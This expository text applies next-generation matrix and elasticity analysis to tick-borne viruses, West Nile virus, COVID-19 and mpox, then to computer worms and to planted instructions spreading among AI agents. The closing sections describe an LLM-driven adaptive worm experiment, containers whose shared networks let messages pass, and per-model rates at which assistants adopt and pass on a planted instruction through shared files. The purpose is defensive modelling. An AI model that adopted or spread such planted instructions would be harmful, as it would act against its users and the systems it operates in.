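Counting every infection equally is reasonable only if all infections do similar harm. Below the threshold, an analyst can include harm exactly by multiplying each row of (I − K)⁻¹ by the harm per infection of that type before summing each column. In the controlled fleet, if a compromised S agent does five times as much damage as a compromised N agent, perhaps because it can make payments, an N introduction causes 2.27 units of harm and an S introduction causes 5.94. N introductions lead to more infections, but S introductions do more harm whenever a compromised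 S agent does more than 1.37 times as much damage as a compromised N agent.

For outbreaks that may be growing, *Dynamic shift in the dominant transmission route of clade Ib monkeypox virus* (2026) multiplies K by a diagonal matrix, M, that contains the probability of death from infection at each age. Each entry of MK is the expected number of deaths in one group from infections caused by one infected member of another. The study then calculates elasticities for the dominant eigenvalue of MK, updating K as immunity builds up. Multiplying every probability of death by the same number leaves these elasticities unchanged, so only the relative differences between ages matter. The same method works for hospital admissions or any other harm that is proportional to infections. *Optimal vaccine allocation for COVID-19 in the Netherlands* (Miura, Leung and colleagues, 2021), by several of the same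 researchers, also let planners choose between minimising infections, hospital admissions and deaths.

At the start of the simulated mpox outbreak, people aged 15 to 24 are the best target for reducing both infections and deaths. By day 200, as sexual transmission declines, the best targets for reducing deaths are people aged 15 to 19 and children under 5. That result depends on how much deadlier mpox is for young children. With cruder death rates from South Kivu, which differ less by age, the contribution of children under 5 shrank. The model also assumes the same generation time for sexual and non-sexual transmission, although recent studies suggest that sexual transmission is faster. If so, a ranking by growth rate might favour sexually active groups more early on.

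The eigenvalue of MK is useful as an index for short-term priorities, but it doesn't predict how deaths will grow. Once the case mix has settled, deaths grow by a factor of R0 per generation, whatever the death rates are. Repeated multiplication by MK instead applies the death rates again in every generation, as if a more deadly infection were also more contagious.

In the agent example, with the baseline K and five times as much harm per S infection, S has a class elasticity of 0.79 for MK, compared with 0.35 for R0. A 10 per cent cut in what S agents catch prevents 7.6 per cent of the harm in the next generation, compared with 6.1 per cent for a 10 per cent cut in what N agents pass on. Over three generations, the N measure prevents more harm, 12.4 per cent against 11.2, because it slows the outbreak more. A defender can compare measures directly by projecting infections a few generations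 ahead and multiplying by the harm of each.

MK is most misleading when some hosts spread an infection without suffering harm. Matsuoka points out that an agent without permission to carry out a destructive instruction can still pass it to agents that have it. If N agents did no harm, their row of MK and their class elasticity would both be zero. Yet they cause 59 per cent of new infections in S agents in the baseline fleet, and reducing their onward transmission would still slow the outbreak more than the same percentage reduction for S agents.

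## What the analysis has found in animal and human disease

Elasticity analysis is useful for studying ticks, the subject of Matser and colleagues' 2009 paper, because the same infection can spread among them by several routes, and counting infected ticks doesn't show which route sustains it.

### Three routes between ticks

A tick takes one blood meal in each of its three active stages: larva, nymph and adult. It can catch an infection from an infected animal (systemic transmission) or from an infected tick feeding close by on the same animal, even if that animal is immune (co-feeding transmission). An infected female can also pass the infection to her eggs.

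Matser and colleagues' matrix for Kyasanur Forest disease, a tick-borne virus in India, had five types: ticks infected as eggs, larvae, nymphs or adults, and all vertebrate hosts together. The stage at infection matters because it determines how many meals a tick has left, and so how many chances it has to transmit the virus. When they added up the elasticities by route, they found that transmission from female ticks to their eggs was important for this virus, which is unusual among the well-studied tick-borne infections.

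*Co-feeding transmission in Lyme disease pathogens* reviews several next-generation matrix analyses, which generally found that tick-borne encephalitis virus needs co-feeding to spread, while the bacteria that cause Lyme disease can spread by systemic transmission alone. The likely reason is that viruses of the encephalitis group make a rodent infectious for only two or three days, so few ticks bite it in time, whereas Lyme bacteria cause chronic infections in mammals.

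*Persistence of Pathogens with Short Infectious Periods in Seasonal Tick Populations* examines one of these viruses, Powassan virus, in North America. It divides ticks and rodents into 15 types by month of infection. To fill each column of K, the researchers added one infected tick or rodent to a simulated population and counted the infections it caused, removing each new case before it could infect others.

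When the researchers removed one transmission route at a time from the model, the virus died out without co-feeding but could persist without either of the other two. The elasticity ranking of co-feeding and systemic transmission, however, reversed as the assumed co-feeding rate rose. That rate is unknown in the wild. The researchers treated laboratory measurements as upper limits and inferred that the true rate is intermediate, because an intermediate rate best reproduced the low but steady share of wild ticks that carry the virus.

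The best life stage to target is uncertain for a similar reason. R0 responds most to the survival and feeding of nymphs when there is little egg transmission and much co-feeding, but larvae matter more, and nymphs less, as egg transmission increases and co-feeding decreases. The accepted estimate is that 0.1 per cent of eggs inherit the virus, but one small field sample suggests the figure could be above 1 per cent.

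### Kyasanur Forest disease

Kyasanur Forest disease causes 400 to 500 reported human cases a year in south India and kills up to 10 per cent of patients. People catch it from ticks but don't pass it on. Control has focused on monkeys, with advice to burn their carcasses and spread insecticide within 50 feet of each reported monkey death.

Hassall, Burthe and colleagues (2023), in *Using mechanistic models to highlight research priorities for tick-borne zoonotic diseases*, split the single vertebrate type into small mammals, birds and monkeys, making seven types in all. They ran the model 100 times for each of five habitats, first in a version where cattle density determines the number of ticks and then in one where habitat does. These are the largest average elasticities from the cattle version, and the habitat version gives nearly the same values.

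| Source of infection | Newly infected | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Tick infected as a nymph | Egg | 0.23 |
| Tick infected as an egg | Small mammal | 0.20 |
| Tick infected as an egg | Egg | 0.17 |
| Small mammal | Nymph | 0.17 |

Three of these entries form a loop. A tick infected as an egg bites and infects a small mammal, the mammal infects a nymph, and the nymph grows into an adult that lays infected eggs. The egg-to-egg entry covers ticks that were infected as eggs and lay infected eggs themselves, which requires no infected mammal.

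Across all the runs, systemic transmission had a combined elasticity of 0.48 and egg transmission 0.46. The systemic total covers two infections, from tick to host and from host to tick. Hosts don't infect each other in this model, so each step accounts for half the total, or 0.24. A 10 per cent cut in hosts' susceptibility would therefore lower R0 by only about 2.4 per cent, compared with about 4.6 per cent for the same cut in egg transmission.

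Removing egg transmission completely has a far larger effect than its elasticity suggests. Average R0 falls from 1.83 to 0.14 in the cattle version and from 1.05 to 0.07 in the habitat version, because the loop in the table can't close without infected eggs. This route matters most in the ranking and most needs field evidence, because nobody has shown that the main tick species pass the virus to their eggs in the wild. If they don't, the model can't explain how the disease persists and must be underestimating some other route.

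The result for monkeys is more robust to that uncertainty. Small mammals contribute 85 per cent of systemic transmission, birds 12 per cent and monkeys 2 per cent, so halving monkeys' susceptibility would lower R0 by only about a quarter of one per cent. But the model estimates the chance that a tick bites each kind of host largely from how common that host is, and small mammals make up more than 90 per cent of the hosts in every habitat. Much of the data on the hosts ticks actually feed on dates from before 1972, and the figures for how tick numbers vary with habitat come from Europe.

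Hassall and colleagues recommend that research and management look beyond monkeys, but they did not test whether controlling ticks on small mammals works better than the current practice. Treating the ground around dead monkeys could still be useful despite a low elasticity. If infected ticks gather there, as health workers have long assumed, the treatment could protect people nearby without noticeably changing R0.

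### West Nile virus in three habitats

West Nile virus circulates between mosquitoes and birds. People can catch it from mosquitoes but don't infect them. Ferraguti, Dimas Martins and Artzy-Randrup (2023), in *Quantifying the invasion risk of West Nile virus*, modelled house sparrows, humans and three kinds of *Culex pipiens* mosquito in natural, rural and urban parts of southern Spain. The *pipiens* form prefers to bite birds, the *molestus* form prefers people, and the third kind is a hybrid of the two. The model used mosquito numbers from field collections in spring and summer.

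The researchers calculated elasticities for every parameter in each habitat. R0 responded most to the mosquitoes' feeding preferences and to the transmission rate between mosquitoes and birds. The *pipiens* form contributed most to R0 in all three habitats. Hybrids contributed little, although many researchers consider them the most dangerous form because they may bite both birds and people.

The structure of K limits what these elasticities can show. Because infections alternate between birds and mosquitoes, birds have a class elasticity of exactly one half in every habitat, and the three mosquito types share the other half. Humans have a class elasticity of zero because they infect nobody, and the entries for infections from mosquitoes to people also have zero elasticity. A public health agency might care most about those entries, and ranking the mosquitoes by them gives a different order.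 In natural habitats, the expected number of human infections per infected mosquito was highest for *molestus*, with 40.5 per cent of the total for the three types, followed by hybrids with 37.1 per cent and *pipiens* with 22.4 per cent. Total human cases would also depend on how many mosquitoes of each type were infected.

Removing one mosquito type may also help the others, because they compete. In spring, R0 was relatively low in the rural and urban models when all three types were present, which Ferraguti and colleagues attribute to competition. An elasticity calculated with the other types' numbers held fixed would not include this effect.

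The habitat comparison calls for caution for two reasons. The natural habitat had the highest R0, but field workers recorded no mosquito bites on sparrows there, so the researchers had to assume feeding preferences, which are among the quantities that affect R0 most. The model also gives an R0 below 1 in every habitat and season, although the virus is known to circulate in the region. The model leaves out other bird species, which might explain the discrepancy.

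### COVID-19 in Belgium

A single matrix K describes an outbreak at one moment. Angeli, Caetano and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the role of children in the COVID-19 pandemic in Belgium*, recalculated the matrix 34 times between November 2020 and February 2022 to see how the importance of nine age groups changed. The dominant eigenvalue of each matrix is the effective reproduction number, R_t, which accounts for existing immunity and current behaviour.

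The contact data came from CoMix, a survey in which a representative sample of Belgians recorded whom they met. The researchers corrected for the tendency of repeat participants to report fewer contacts and, like Korir and Vizi, adjusted the data so that the total contacts between any two groups were the same whichever group reported them. They combined these data with estimates of how easily each age group catches and transmits the virus. Belgium lacked repeated antibody surveys, so they took the number of susceptible people in each group from a simulation of infections, vaccinations and waning immunity.

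With nine groups, the average class elasticity is 0.11. This table shows some of the highest values.

| Date | Age group | Class elasticity | R_t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2021 | 0–5 | 0.32 | 1.09 |
| 2 March 2021 | 6–11 | 0.38 | 1.04 |
| 18 March 2021 | 18–29 | 0.29 | 1.07 |
| 28 April 2021 | 6–11 | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| 23 June 2021 | 30–39 | 0.36 | 1.02 |
| 17 September 2021 | 0–5 | 0.43 | 1.05 |
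| 21 January 2022 | 30–39 | 0.36 | 0.96 |

In November and December 2020, adults aged 18 to 59 were the main contributors and children under 12 contributed little. After the Christmas holidays, the average number of daily contacts reported for under-18s more than doubled, from 5.1 to 11.9, and the Alpha variant was spreading. Within weeks, children under 12 became important contributors. Their contribution fell during the stricter controls around Easter, rose again when the controls eased, and was marginal by August. In September, schools reopened while children under 12 were still unvaccinated, and the class elasticity of the youngest group peaked.

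Groups with many contacts weren't always important. Teenagers aged 12 to 17 met many people but usually mattered little, apparently because they mixed mostly with each other and were less susceptible than adults. They mattered more in May and June 2021, when they mixed more with adults.

Class elasticities are shares of a total, so a high value doesn't necessarily mean that a group is causing growth. On 28 April, children under 12 had a combined class elasticity of 0.65, but R_t was 0.90 and the outbreak was shrinking. The ranking had more practical importance by September, when R_t was 1.05. Angeli and colleagues calculate that 14 per cent fewer susceptible children aged 6 to 11 at the start of the school year would have brought R_t just below 1. This is a fall in R_t of about 4.8 per cent, which implies a class elasticity of roughly 0.34 for that group. For children under 6, whose class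 elasticity was 0.43, about 11 per cent fewer susceptible children would have been enough.

These figures are hypothetical and describe the effect of having fewer susceptible children. A vaccine that didn't block every infection would have had to reach more than 14 per cent of the group to have the same effect. The figures also don't justify closing schools. The study cites evidence that closures reduced transmission but harmed children's education and mental health, and the ranking doesn't account for those harms.

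Some of the changes look suspiciously fast. Each group gets a score from 0 to 3 according to how many of its importance measures are above average, and people aged 18 to 29 went from 0 on 17 September to 3 on 1 October. Bars and nightclubs were reopening, but sampling error in the survey could also have contributed. Angeli and colleagues acknowledge that uncertainty in contacts and susceptibility probably affects which differences between ages are statistically significant, and they leave a full analysis of these errors to future work.

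### Why rankings expire

An invented example shows how a group can rise in the ranking without changing its behaviour. Each infected adult infects 1.0 adults and 0.3 children, and each infected child infects 0.3 adults and 0.6 children. Vaccination then makes half the adults immune, which halves the adult row of K. Separately, schools reopen, which doubles the number of children each child infects.

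| Situation | R_t | Adults' class elasticity | Children's class elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.16 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| Half of adults immune | 0.77 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| Schools reopen | 1.42 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Both | 1.26 | 0.07 | 0.93 |

Vaccinating adults makes children the leading group even though children's behavior hasn't changed. A successful intervention therefore tends to make its target less important. If schools also reopen, almost all further progress has to come from children, and a health agency still using the original ranking would target the wrong group.

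Immunity from infection has a similar effect, because the groups infected most often run out of susceptible people first. Controls on contacts can change the ranking faster, since people can alter whom they meet within days. Angeli and colleagues found that changes in contacts explained most of the shift in elasticities in Belgium in July and August 2021, even though susceptibility among teenagers and young adults fell steeply that summer as they were vaccinated.

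A more contagious variant doesn't necessarily change the ranking. If it raises every entry of K by the same percentage, R_t rises but the elasticities stay the same. Alpha could have affected the ranking in Belgium because some studies associate it with higher susceptibility in children.

The number of people left to protect also changes. If group i has S_i susceptible members, immunising one of them reduces row i of K by the fraction 1/S_i, so R_t falls by approximately the fraction e_i/S_i, where e_i is the group's class elasticity. Suppose one group has a class elasticity of 0.3 and 3 million susceptible members, and another has 0.2 and 1 million. Each dose given to the second group lowers R_t twice as much, despite its lower class elasticity. Rankings for vaccination should therefore use the elasticity per susceptible person, and be updated as the elasticities and the numbers of susceptible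 people change.

### Mpox and a change of route

In the Belgian study, much of the change came from policy and behaviour. *Dynamic shift in the dominant transmission route of clade Ib monkeypox virus* shows that an outbreak can overturn a ranking even if nobody intervenes. It models the Kamituga area of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where mpox spread through sex and other close contact.

Each type in this model combines an age group with the route by which the person caught the infection. The route matters because people who catch mpox through sex tend to have more sexual partners than average, but one of those partners has already been infected. People who catch it another way have a more typical number of partners, all of whom may be susceptible. K therefore has four blocks, one for each combination of the route by which a person was infected and the route by which they infect others.

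R0 is 1.31 in the main scenario and depends mostly on the two blocks for sexual transmission. People with many partners tend to catch the infection early and then become immune, so the average number of partners among newly infected people who are sexually active falls from 2.6 at the start to 1.6 later on. R_t eventually falls to 0.45, and a growing share of the remaining infections comes from non-sexual contact. This is why people aged 15 to 24, the best targets at the start, contribute relatively less to onward transmission by day 200.

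How long the first ranking stays useful depends on how easily mpox spreads within households, which is poorly known. The researchers raised household transmission and lowered sexual transmission while keeping R0 at 1.31. When the number of non-sexual infections caused by someone who was infected non-sexually rose from 0.11 to 0.67, the share of infections caused by sexual transmission fell from a majority to 41 per cent. The epidemic was also larger and the switch between routes came earlier, so two outbreaks that start with the same R0 can need new targets at different times.

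A health agency can watch for this switch without recalculating K. A falling average number of partners among new cases, or a growing share of cases in young children, would suggest that the original targets are out of date. The agency would need to collect information on partners from the beginning to notice a fall in their average number.

### Matching the data without testing the ranking

These models agree with some observations. The mpox model reproduces the ages of reported cases in Kamituga fairly well, although it underestimates the share of cases among people in their late teens and early twenties. In Belgium, reported cases rose from late February 2021, particularly among children aged 6 to 11, whose calculated elasticity was also high at the time. The Belgian matrices match R_t exactly, but only because the researchers scaled them to do so.

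The ages of cases test the case mix, w. A ranking also depends on reproductive value, v, which case counts don't reveal. Consider two invented matrices, with columns as the source of infection and adults listed before children:

```
K1 = | 1.10  0.15 |     K2 = | 0.50  1.05 |
     | 0.50  0.45 |          | 0.10  1.05 |
```

Both scenarios give an R0 of 1.2 and a case mix of 60 per cent adults and 40 per cent children, so case counts from a settled outbreak can't distinguish them. But adults keep the outbreak going in the first, infecting children along the way, while children do most of the spreading in the second. The class elasticity for adults is therefore 0.88 in the first and 0.18 in the second. Cutting transmission from adults by 10 per cent lowers R0 to 1.09 in the first but only to 1.18 in the second.

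Contact surveys and contact tracing, which records who infected whom, help to tell such cases apart. Neither shows whether a real measure would change the entries as much as planned. To test that, a health agency would need to apply the measure to one group in some places but not in others, then compare the difference in growth with the prediction. None of the studies described here did this. The Easter controls in Belgium can't replace such a trial because they affected schools, work and social life at the same time.

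Such a trial would also need to be large. A measure that cut transmission from children aged 6 to 11 by 10 per cent, when their class elasticity was 0.38, would have lowered R_t by about 0.04. In Belgium, R_t sometimes changed by more than 0.1 between consecutive surveys. The Kyasanur Forest ranking might be easier to test, because the predicted contrast between small mammals and monkeys is large. Researchers could treat small mammals for ticks in some forest plots and the sites of monkey deaths in others, and then count infected ticks in both.

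## Application to worms on networks of computers and devices

Intervention rankings are hard to test in field trials in forests and schools but easier to test on computers. Researchers can release a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, into an isolated network, record which machine infected which, and then repeat the trial. The next-generation matrix, K, needs little change. Host types become classes of device, such as Windows machines, Linux servers and cameras, and each successful compromise counts as an infection. The three standard defences act on different parts of K.

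| Defence | What it changes | What it lowers in K |
|---|---|---|
| Patching | The chance that an attack on a device succeeds | The row of that device's class |
| Isolation | Which classes can reach each other | The entries for the blocked routes |
| Reimaging (wiping a device and reinstalling its software) | How long a device stays infected | The column of that device's class |

A device that defenders reimage but don't patch is susceptible again as soon as it restarts.

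Ghosh and Kumar (2026), in *Internet malware propagation*, compare patching (which they call vaccination) with treating infected devices in a model of internet-connected devices such as smart-home equipment. A 1 per cent increase in the treatment rate lowers their threshold quantity by 0.498 per cent, and the same increase in the patching rate lowers it by 0.240 per cent. The model's F counts the activation of a latent device as a new infection, so the threshold quantity is the square root of R0 as defined here. The elasticities of R0 are therefore twice as large, about −1 for treatment and −0.48 for patching. The elasticity for treatment is close to −1 because infected devices hardly ever stop spreading the malware in any other way. Patching has less effect partly because owners already protect their devices about as quickly by resetting them.

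The simulations agree with this order. The number of infected devices peaks at about 800 million with no controls. It is on the order of 100 million with vaccination alone and 100,000 with treatment alone, and stays below 150 with both. However, the elasticities apply to a network in equilibrium, where only about 2 per cent of devices are still susceptible, while the simulations start with a billion susceptible devices and none protected. With both controls in place, R0 is about 0.35 at the equilibrium and about 28 at the start of the simulation. Defenders facing a new worm are in a situation closer to the start of the simulation.

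Ghosh and Kumar put all devices in one class and leave differences between them to future work. Their model can be used to compare kinds of defence, but not to determine which devices to defend first.

### Ranking individual machines and links

If a defender has a map of which machines can reach which, each machine can be treated as its own host type. Let A be a matrix with a 1 wherever the column's machine has a link to the row's machine and a 0 elsewhere. If every link passes on infection at the same rate β, and defenders clean up every machine at the same rate δ, then K is A multiplied by β/δ. R0 is then β/δ times λ, the dominant eigenvalue of A, so lowering λ by 10 per cent lowers R0 by 10 per cent.

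Restrepo, Ott and Hunt (2006), in *Characterizing the dynamical importance of network nodes and links*, define the importance of a machine or link as the fraction by which λ falls when it is gone, a definition that the catalogue *Zoo of Centralities* (2025) still uses. They approximate it from the two eigenvectors:

```
importance of the link from j to i = v_i w_j / (λ × v·w)
importance of machine k            = v_k w_k / (v·w)
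```

These are the elasticity of a single entry and the class elasticity under other names. Removing a machine empties both its row and its column, but once the row is empty, emptying the column has no further effect, because a machine that can't catch the infection can't pass it on. Its importance is therefore not twice its class elasticity.

The most connected machine isn't always the most important. In an invented network, five machines all link to one another. One of the five, the bridge, also links to a hub, and the hub links to nine machines that have no other connections. All links work in both directions, and λ is 4.11.

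| Machine removed | Links | Class elasticity | Exact fall in λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 5 | 0.215 | 27.1% |
| Another of the five | 4 | 0.174 | 17.0% |
| Hub | 10 | 0.058 | 2.7% |

The hub has the most links, but most of them lead to machines that can only pass the infection back to it. *Relating Topological Determinants of Complex Networks to Their Spectral Properties* (Castellano and Pastor-Satorras, 2017) shows that λ for a whole network depends mainly on the biggest hub with its immediate neighbours and on the most densely connected core. A hub and its neighbours have a λ equal to the square root of the number of neighbours, while five fully linked machines have a λ of 4. A hub would need more than 16 neighbours to exceed that.

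Restrepo and colleagues tested their ranking on an email network (64,385 nodes), a map of the networks that make up the internet (21,885 nodes) and a map of interactions between yeast proteins (2,361 nodes). They removed nodes one at a time, recalculating after each removal. Removing the most important node each time lowered λ faster than removing the best-connected one, and much faster than removing nodes at random. In the email network, some nodes whose number of incoming links times number of outgoing links was between 1 and 5 were far more important than others with a product of around 10,000.

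These tests measured λ and did not simulate infections. They also treated the three maps as complete, although all were samples of larger networks. Incomplete maps are a particular problem for this method because a single missing link can hide a bridge. Counting a machine's links requires much less information, so it may be safer when the map is poor.

Closing a connection is often less disruptive than taking a machine offline. Tong and colleagues (2012), in *Gelling, and melting, large graphs by edge manipulation*, therefore ask which links to delete to contain a spreading process, and which to add to speed one up. Chen, Tong and colleagues develop this work in *Eigen-Optimization on Large Graphs by Edge Manipulation*. Testing every set of links is impractical, since there are about 10²³ ways to choose 10 links from 1,000. Scoring each link separately with the eigenvectors is fast but approximate.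 *Dynamical importance and network perturbations* (2024) points out that many such approximations assume very small changes, whereas deleting a link changes an entry in the adjacency matrix from 1 to 0.

Rankings become unreliable when the two largest eigenvalues are close together, as with groups that barely infect each other. *Sensitivity of Perron and Fiedler eigenpairs to structural perturbations of a network* (2025) recommends checking for this before each new removal. In the invented network, removing the bridge leaves two separate parts that each have a λ of 3, so no single further removal lowers λ.

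### An experiment with an adaptive worm

Older worms carry a fixed set of attacks, so patching the flaws they exploit stops them. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm that uses a language model to devise a separate attack for each target. Against such a worm, patching one flaw lowers a device's susceptibility but may not bring it to zero. Susceptibility can also rise suddenly when someone publishes a new flaw. The worm succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts on three hosts with flaws disclosed after the model's training ended.

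The researchers released the worm 15 times into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines and let it run for seven days each time. On average, it gained full control of 23.1 hosts and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 62 per cent of the network. Every host had at least one planted weakness and could reach every other host, and none ran defensive software, so the results are not estimates for a typical company network. The rates below come from the paper's counts of attempts and successes for each host.

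| Target class | Hosts | Successes / attempts | Success rate | Average of the hosts' own rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet-connected devices | 4 | 50 / 91 | 55% | 60% |
| Linux machines with a graphics processor (GPU) | 5 | 56 / 108 | 52% | 56% |
| Other Linux machines | 20 | 200 / 657 | 30% | 43% |
| Windows machines | 4 | 31 / 140 | 22% | 23% |

The last two columns differ most for ordinary Linux machines because the worm kept returning to hosts it had failed to compromise, and those failures lower the overall rate.

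An entry of K for this worm is the product of three numbers: how many attempts an infected class-j host makes on class-i hosts, how often those attempts succeed, and how often the worm then copies itself. The experiment gives the second number for each target class, averaged over all attackers, and the third for the whole network (88 per cent). It does not give the first by class of attacker, so no entry of K can be calculated from these data. The paper shows who infected whom only in diagrams. A reader could count infections by source class from these, but the count would not give a removal rate because nobody cleaned up any hosts during the runs.

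The data support a ranking only with strong extra assumptions. If every infected host causes the same number of further infections, regardless of class, and early attempts fall evenly on all 33 hosts, then all reproductive values are equal and each class's elasticity is its share of early infections. That share would be about 58 per cent for ordinary Linux machines, 19 per cent for GPU hosts, 16 per cent for internet-connected devices and 6 per cent for Windows machines. Ordinary Linux machines rank first only because they are the most numerous. Per host, the order is internet-connected devices (4.0 per cent each), GPU hosts (3.8), ordinary Linux machines (2.9) and Windows machines (1.6).

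Operating systems may also be the wrong way to divide these hosts into types. Among the ordinary Linux machines, success rates ranged from 2 to 100 per cent, and the ten easiest targets account for 81 per cent of the class's share. Patching Linux machines at random would therefore help much less than starting with those ten.

### Why a finished outbreak can't reveal R0

Averaging the number of infections each infected host caused in the infection trees gives a misleading estimate of R0. An average run ended with 20.4 infected hosts plus the machine where the worm started. Each of the 20.4 was infected by exactly one other machine, so the average is 20.4/21.4, or 0.95. An analyst who took this for R0 would conclude that the worm was dying out, although it had spread to most of the network.

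The same thing happens with any large outbreak that has run its course. A tree of n machines contains n − 1 infections, so the average number of infections per machine is just below one. A worm that infected all 33 hosts would average 33/34, or 0.97, whether its R0 was 2 or 20. The average is informative only when R0 is below one, and only if it includes introductions that infected no other machines. With an R0 of 0.9, the average outbreak has 10 infected machines, and 9/10 gives the right answer.

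Above the threshold, an analyst should count only the infections caused by hosts that were infected while nearly all the others were still uninfected. This is difficult in a network of 33 hosts, because if R0 were 3, the first three generations would need 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 hosts. Each run also began from a single attacking machine outside the four classes.

Another option is to correct for the shortage of targets by counting an infection as three if only a third of the hosts were still uninfected when it occurred. This assumes that the remaining hosts are as easy to infect as the first ones. Here the easiest hosts tended to be infected first, so the correction would be too small.

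Because nobody cleaned up the hosts, even those infected early had no natural end to their infectious period. But the researchers recorded when each infection happened, so they could count how many infections each early host caused in, for example, its first two days. That would estimate R0 when a defender cleans up every host two days after infection.

### Infected hosts that share computing power

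This worm's design breaks the assumption that infected hosts act independently. The language model needs a powerful GPU, so copies of the worm on ordinary machines send their requests to infected GPU hosts. If one GPU host goes offline, the requests move to another.

In K, each infection is counted under the machine that carried out the attack, so the contribution of the machine that supplied the reasoning is left out. Suppose 30 ordinary hosts and 3 GPU hosts are infected, and each GPU host can support 15 others. Cleaning up one GPU host has no effect on the ordinary hosts, because the remaining two can still support all 30. Cleaning up a second leaves support for only 15, which halves what the ordinary hosts can do, and cleaning up the third stops them. K would give all three GPU hosts the same value, but the value of each depends on how many of the others remain.

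If all infected hosts rely on one overloaded pool of GPUs, their speed of attack is proportional to the pool's capacity. That capacity then multiplies every entry of K, so the elasticity of R0 with respect to it is 1, and no single class can have a higher elasticity. A defender who can cut off a shared pool should therefore consider doing so before ranking the classes.

The main runs could not measure this effect. To save equipment, the researchers served all 15 runs from a shared pool of 30 GPUs outside the test network, so infected GPU hosts added no computing power. They tested GPU hosts separately, giving the worm administrator access in advance. The worm set up a working copy of its language model and launched itself in 22 of 32 attempts, compared with 30 of 32 for copying itself without the model. These tests measured how often the worm can gain a new source of computing power, but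 not how much faster it then spreads from other hosts.

The common pool may also have slowed the worm's spread. Above the threshold, infections should at first grow exponentially, but Guan and colleagues report that growth was linear at first and then slowed. The worm took about five days to reach half the network. The pool could handle only about ten requests at a time for each run, so additional infected hosts may have slowed one another down. The copies also avoided attacking the same target at the same time, which could have had a similar effect. The paper doesn't separate these explanations, but either would reduce the number of infections per host as the outbreak grew.

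Infected hosts also shared any passwords they found. In one run, which the researchers excluded from the results, they had accidentally included the test network's management passwords with the worm, and it spread very quickly. After 80 hours they shut down all the copies except one they had missed. That copy still had the passwords and infected the network again. The clean-up removed nearly all the infections but left the hosts as susceptible as before.

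### When blocked attacks move elsewhere

The worm abandoned a target after too many failed steps and picked another. If other worms do the same, protecting one class of device may redirect attacks to another class instead of preventing them.

Matsuoka's two-class example, with networked N hosts and more isolated S hosts, shows how much replacement infections can reduce an intervention's benefit. Lowering the N-to-N entry reduces R0 by 0.652 per unit. If every N infection prevented this way is replaced by an S infection, the N-to-S entry rises by the same amount, which raises R0 by 0.558 per unit. The net reduction is 0.652 − 0.558 = 0.094 per unit, about a seventh of the original. This remaining benefit comes only from the difference between the two host types' reproductive values, because the infection still happens but in a host that contributes slightly less to later spread.

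If half of the prevented infections are replaced, the benefit is 0.373 per unit. If each prevented infection leads to more than 1.17 S infections, the measure increases R0, which can happen when the second class is easier to attack. In the worm experiment, it took about 4.5 attempts to infect a Windows machine. The same number of attempts on internet-connected devices would produce about 2.5 infections, if those attempts took no longer and enough devices were left to attack.

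Protecting S hosts is riskier. If every infection that N hosts would have caused in S hosts occurs in an N host instead, R0 rises by 0.094 for each unit removed from the N-to-S entry.

This kind of switching also means that equal percentage cuts to what a class catches and what it passes on no longer have the same effect. Cutting what N hosts catch by 10 per cent lowers R0 from 1.092 to 1.021 if the blocked attacks fail, but only to 1.082 if they all succeed against S hosts instead. Cutting what N hosts pass on by 10 per cent, by reimaging them sooner, still lowers R0 to 1.021, because a host that is no longer infected has no attacks to redirect. Against a worm that changes targets, a ranking based on K may therefore place faster reimaging too low and patching a single class too high. To find out how much lower patching should rank, defenders would need to record which target the worm tries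 after each failed attack.

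## Application to spread among AI agents

A harmful instruction can spread among AI agents through the files and messages they are supposed to read, whereas a worm has to break into each new machine. One agent saves the instruction and later copies it into something that another agent reads. Researchers have measured several of these steps in simulated workplaces, but mostly in groups of agents that all run the same model, so the entries of K that link one model to another are still largely unknown.

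### Five factors in each entry

If agents start spreading an instruction as soon as they save it, k_ij is the product of five factors.

| Factor | Meaning in k_ij | Defence that lowers it | Part of K that changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact | Files or messages per day that a type-j agent writes where type-i agents can see them | Separate networks and workspaces | Entries for the blocked routes |
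| Onward reproduction | Share of those items that contain the instruction | Scanning what agents write; limiting outside connections | Column j |
| Encounter | Number of clean type-i agents that read each infected item | Quarantining widely shared files | Column j or single entries |
| Adoption | Chance that a reader saves the instruction and can pass it on | Warnings; checks on what agents save to memory | Row i |
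| Time before clean-up | Days that a type-j agent stays infected | Memory resets | Column j |

For example, Matsuoka's synthetic N-to-S entry of 0.40 could be the product of one file per day, half of all files infected, 0.2 S readers per file, an 80 per cent chance of adoption and 5 days before clean-up. Because these factors are multiplied, cutting any of them by the same percentage lowers the entry equally. The defences therefore differ in how large a cut each can achieve and how many other entries it also lowers.

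Agents can have contact that nobody intended. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, a Tencent study, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) examined 14 publicly documented set-ups for testing agents. In one of them, containers (separate environments for running software) shared a network by default, and the researchers passed three test messages from one container to another. Turning off the receiver's network blocked the transfer. An analyst who assumed that separate containers meant no contact would have entered zero in K instead of a positive number.

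### Rates measured in shared-file workflows

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) measures spread among simulated personal assistants in 36 test workflows. Each workflow has 3 to 12 people, and each person has an assistant with a private memory. The assistants can't message each other, so an instruction spreads only through files that people exchange. The researchers planted an instruction in one file and ran every workflow twice with each of four models. They also ran each model once in three networks of 30 assistants. In these networks, R is the average number of others that each assistant infected, counting only assistants that caught the instruction in the first 15 time steps.

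| Model | Adoption after reading an infected file | New files that repeat the goal | Assistants infected | Early R, larger runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.69 | about 0.4 | 38% | 1.32 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.76 | about 0.4 | 47% | 2.12 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.94 | about 0.85 | 85% | 1.57 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.00 | about 0.85 | 98% | 1.59 |

The models differ more in how often they repeat the goal than in how often they adopt it. DeepSeek's adoption rate is about 1.4 times Luna's, but infected DeepSeek assistants repeat the goal in their files about twice as often as infected Luna assistants.

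The infection figures count every assistant that took up the instruction's goal, including some that could not spread it. With DeepSeek, 98 per cent took up the goal but only 71 per cent also kept the part about passing it on. Assistants that took up only the goal might still do harm, so they belong in a ranking by harm, but they contribute nothing to R0.

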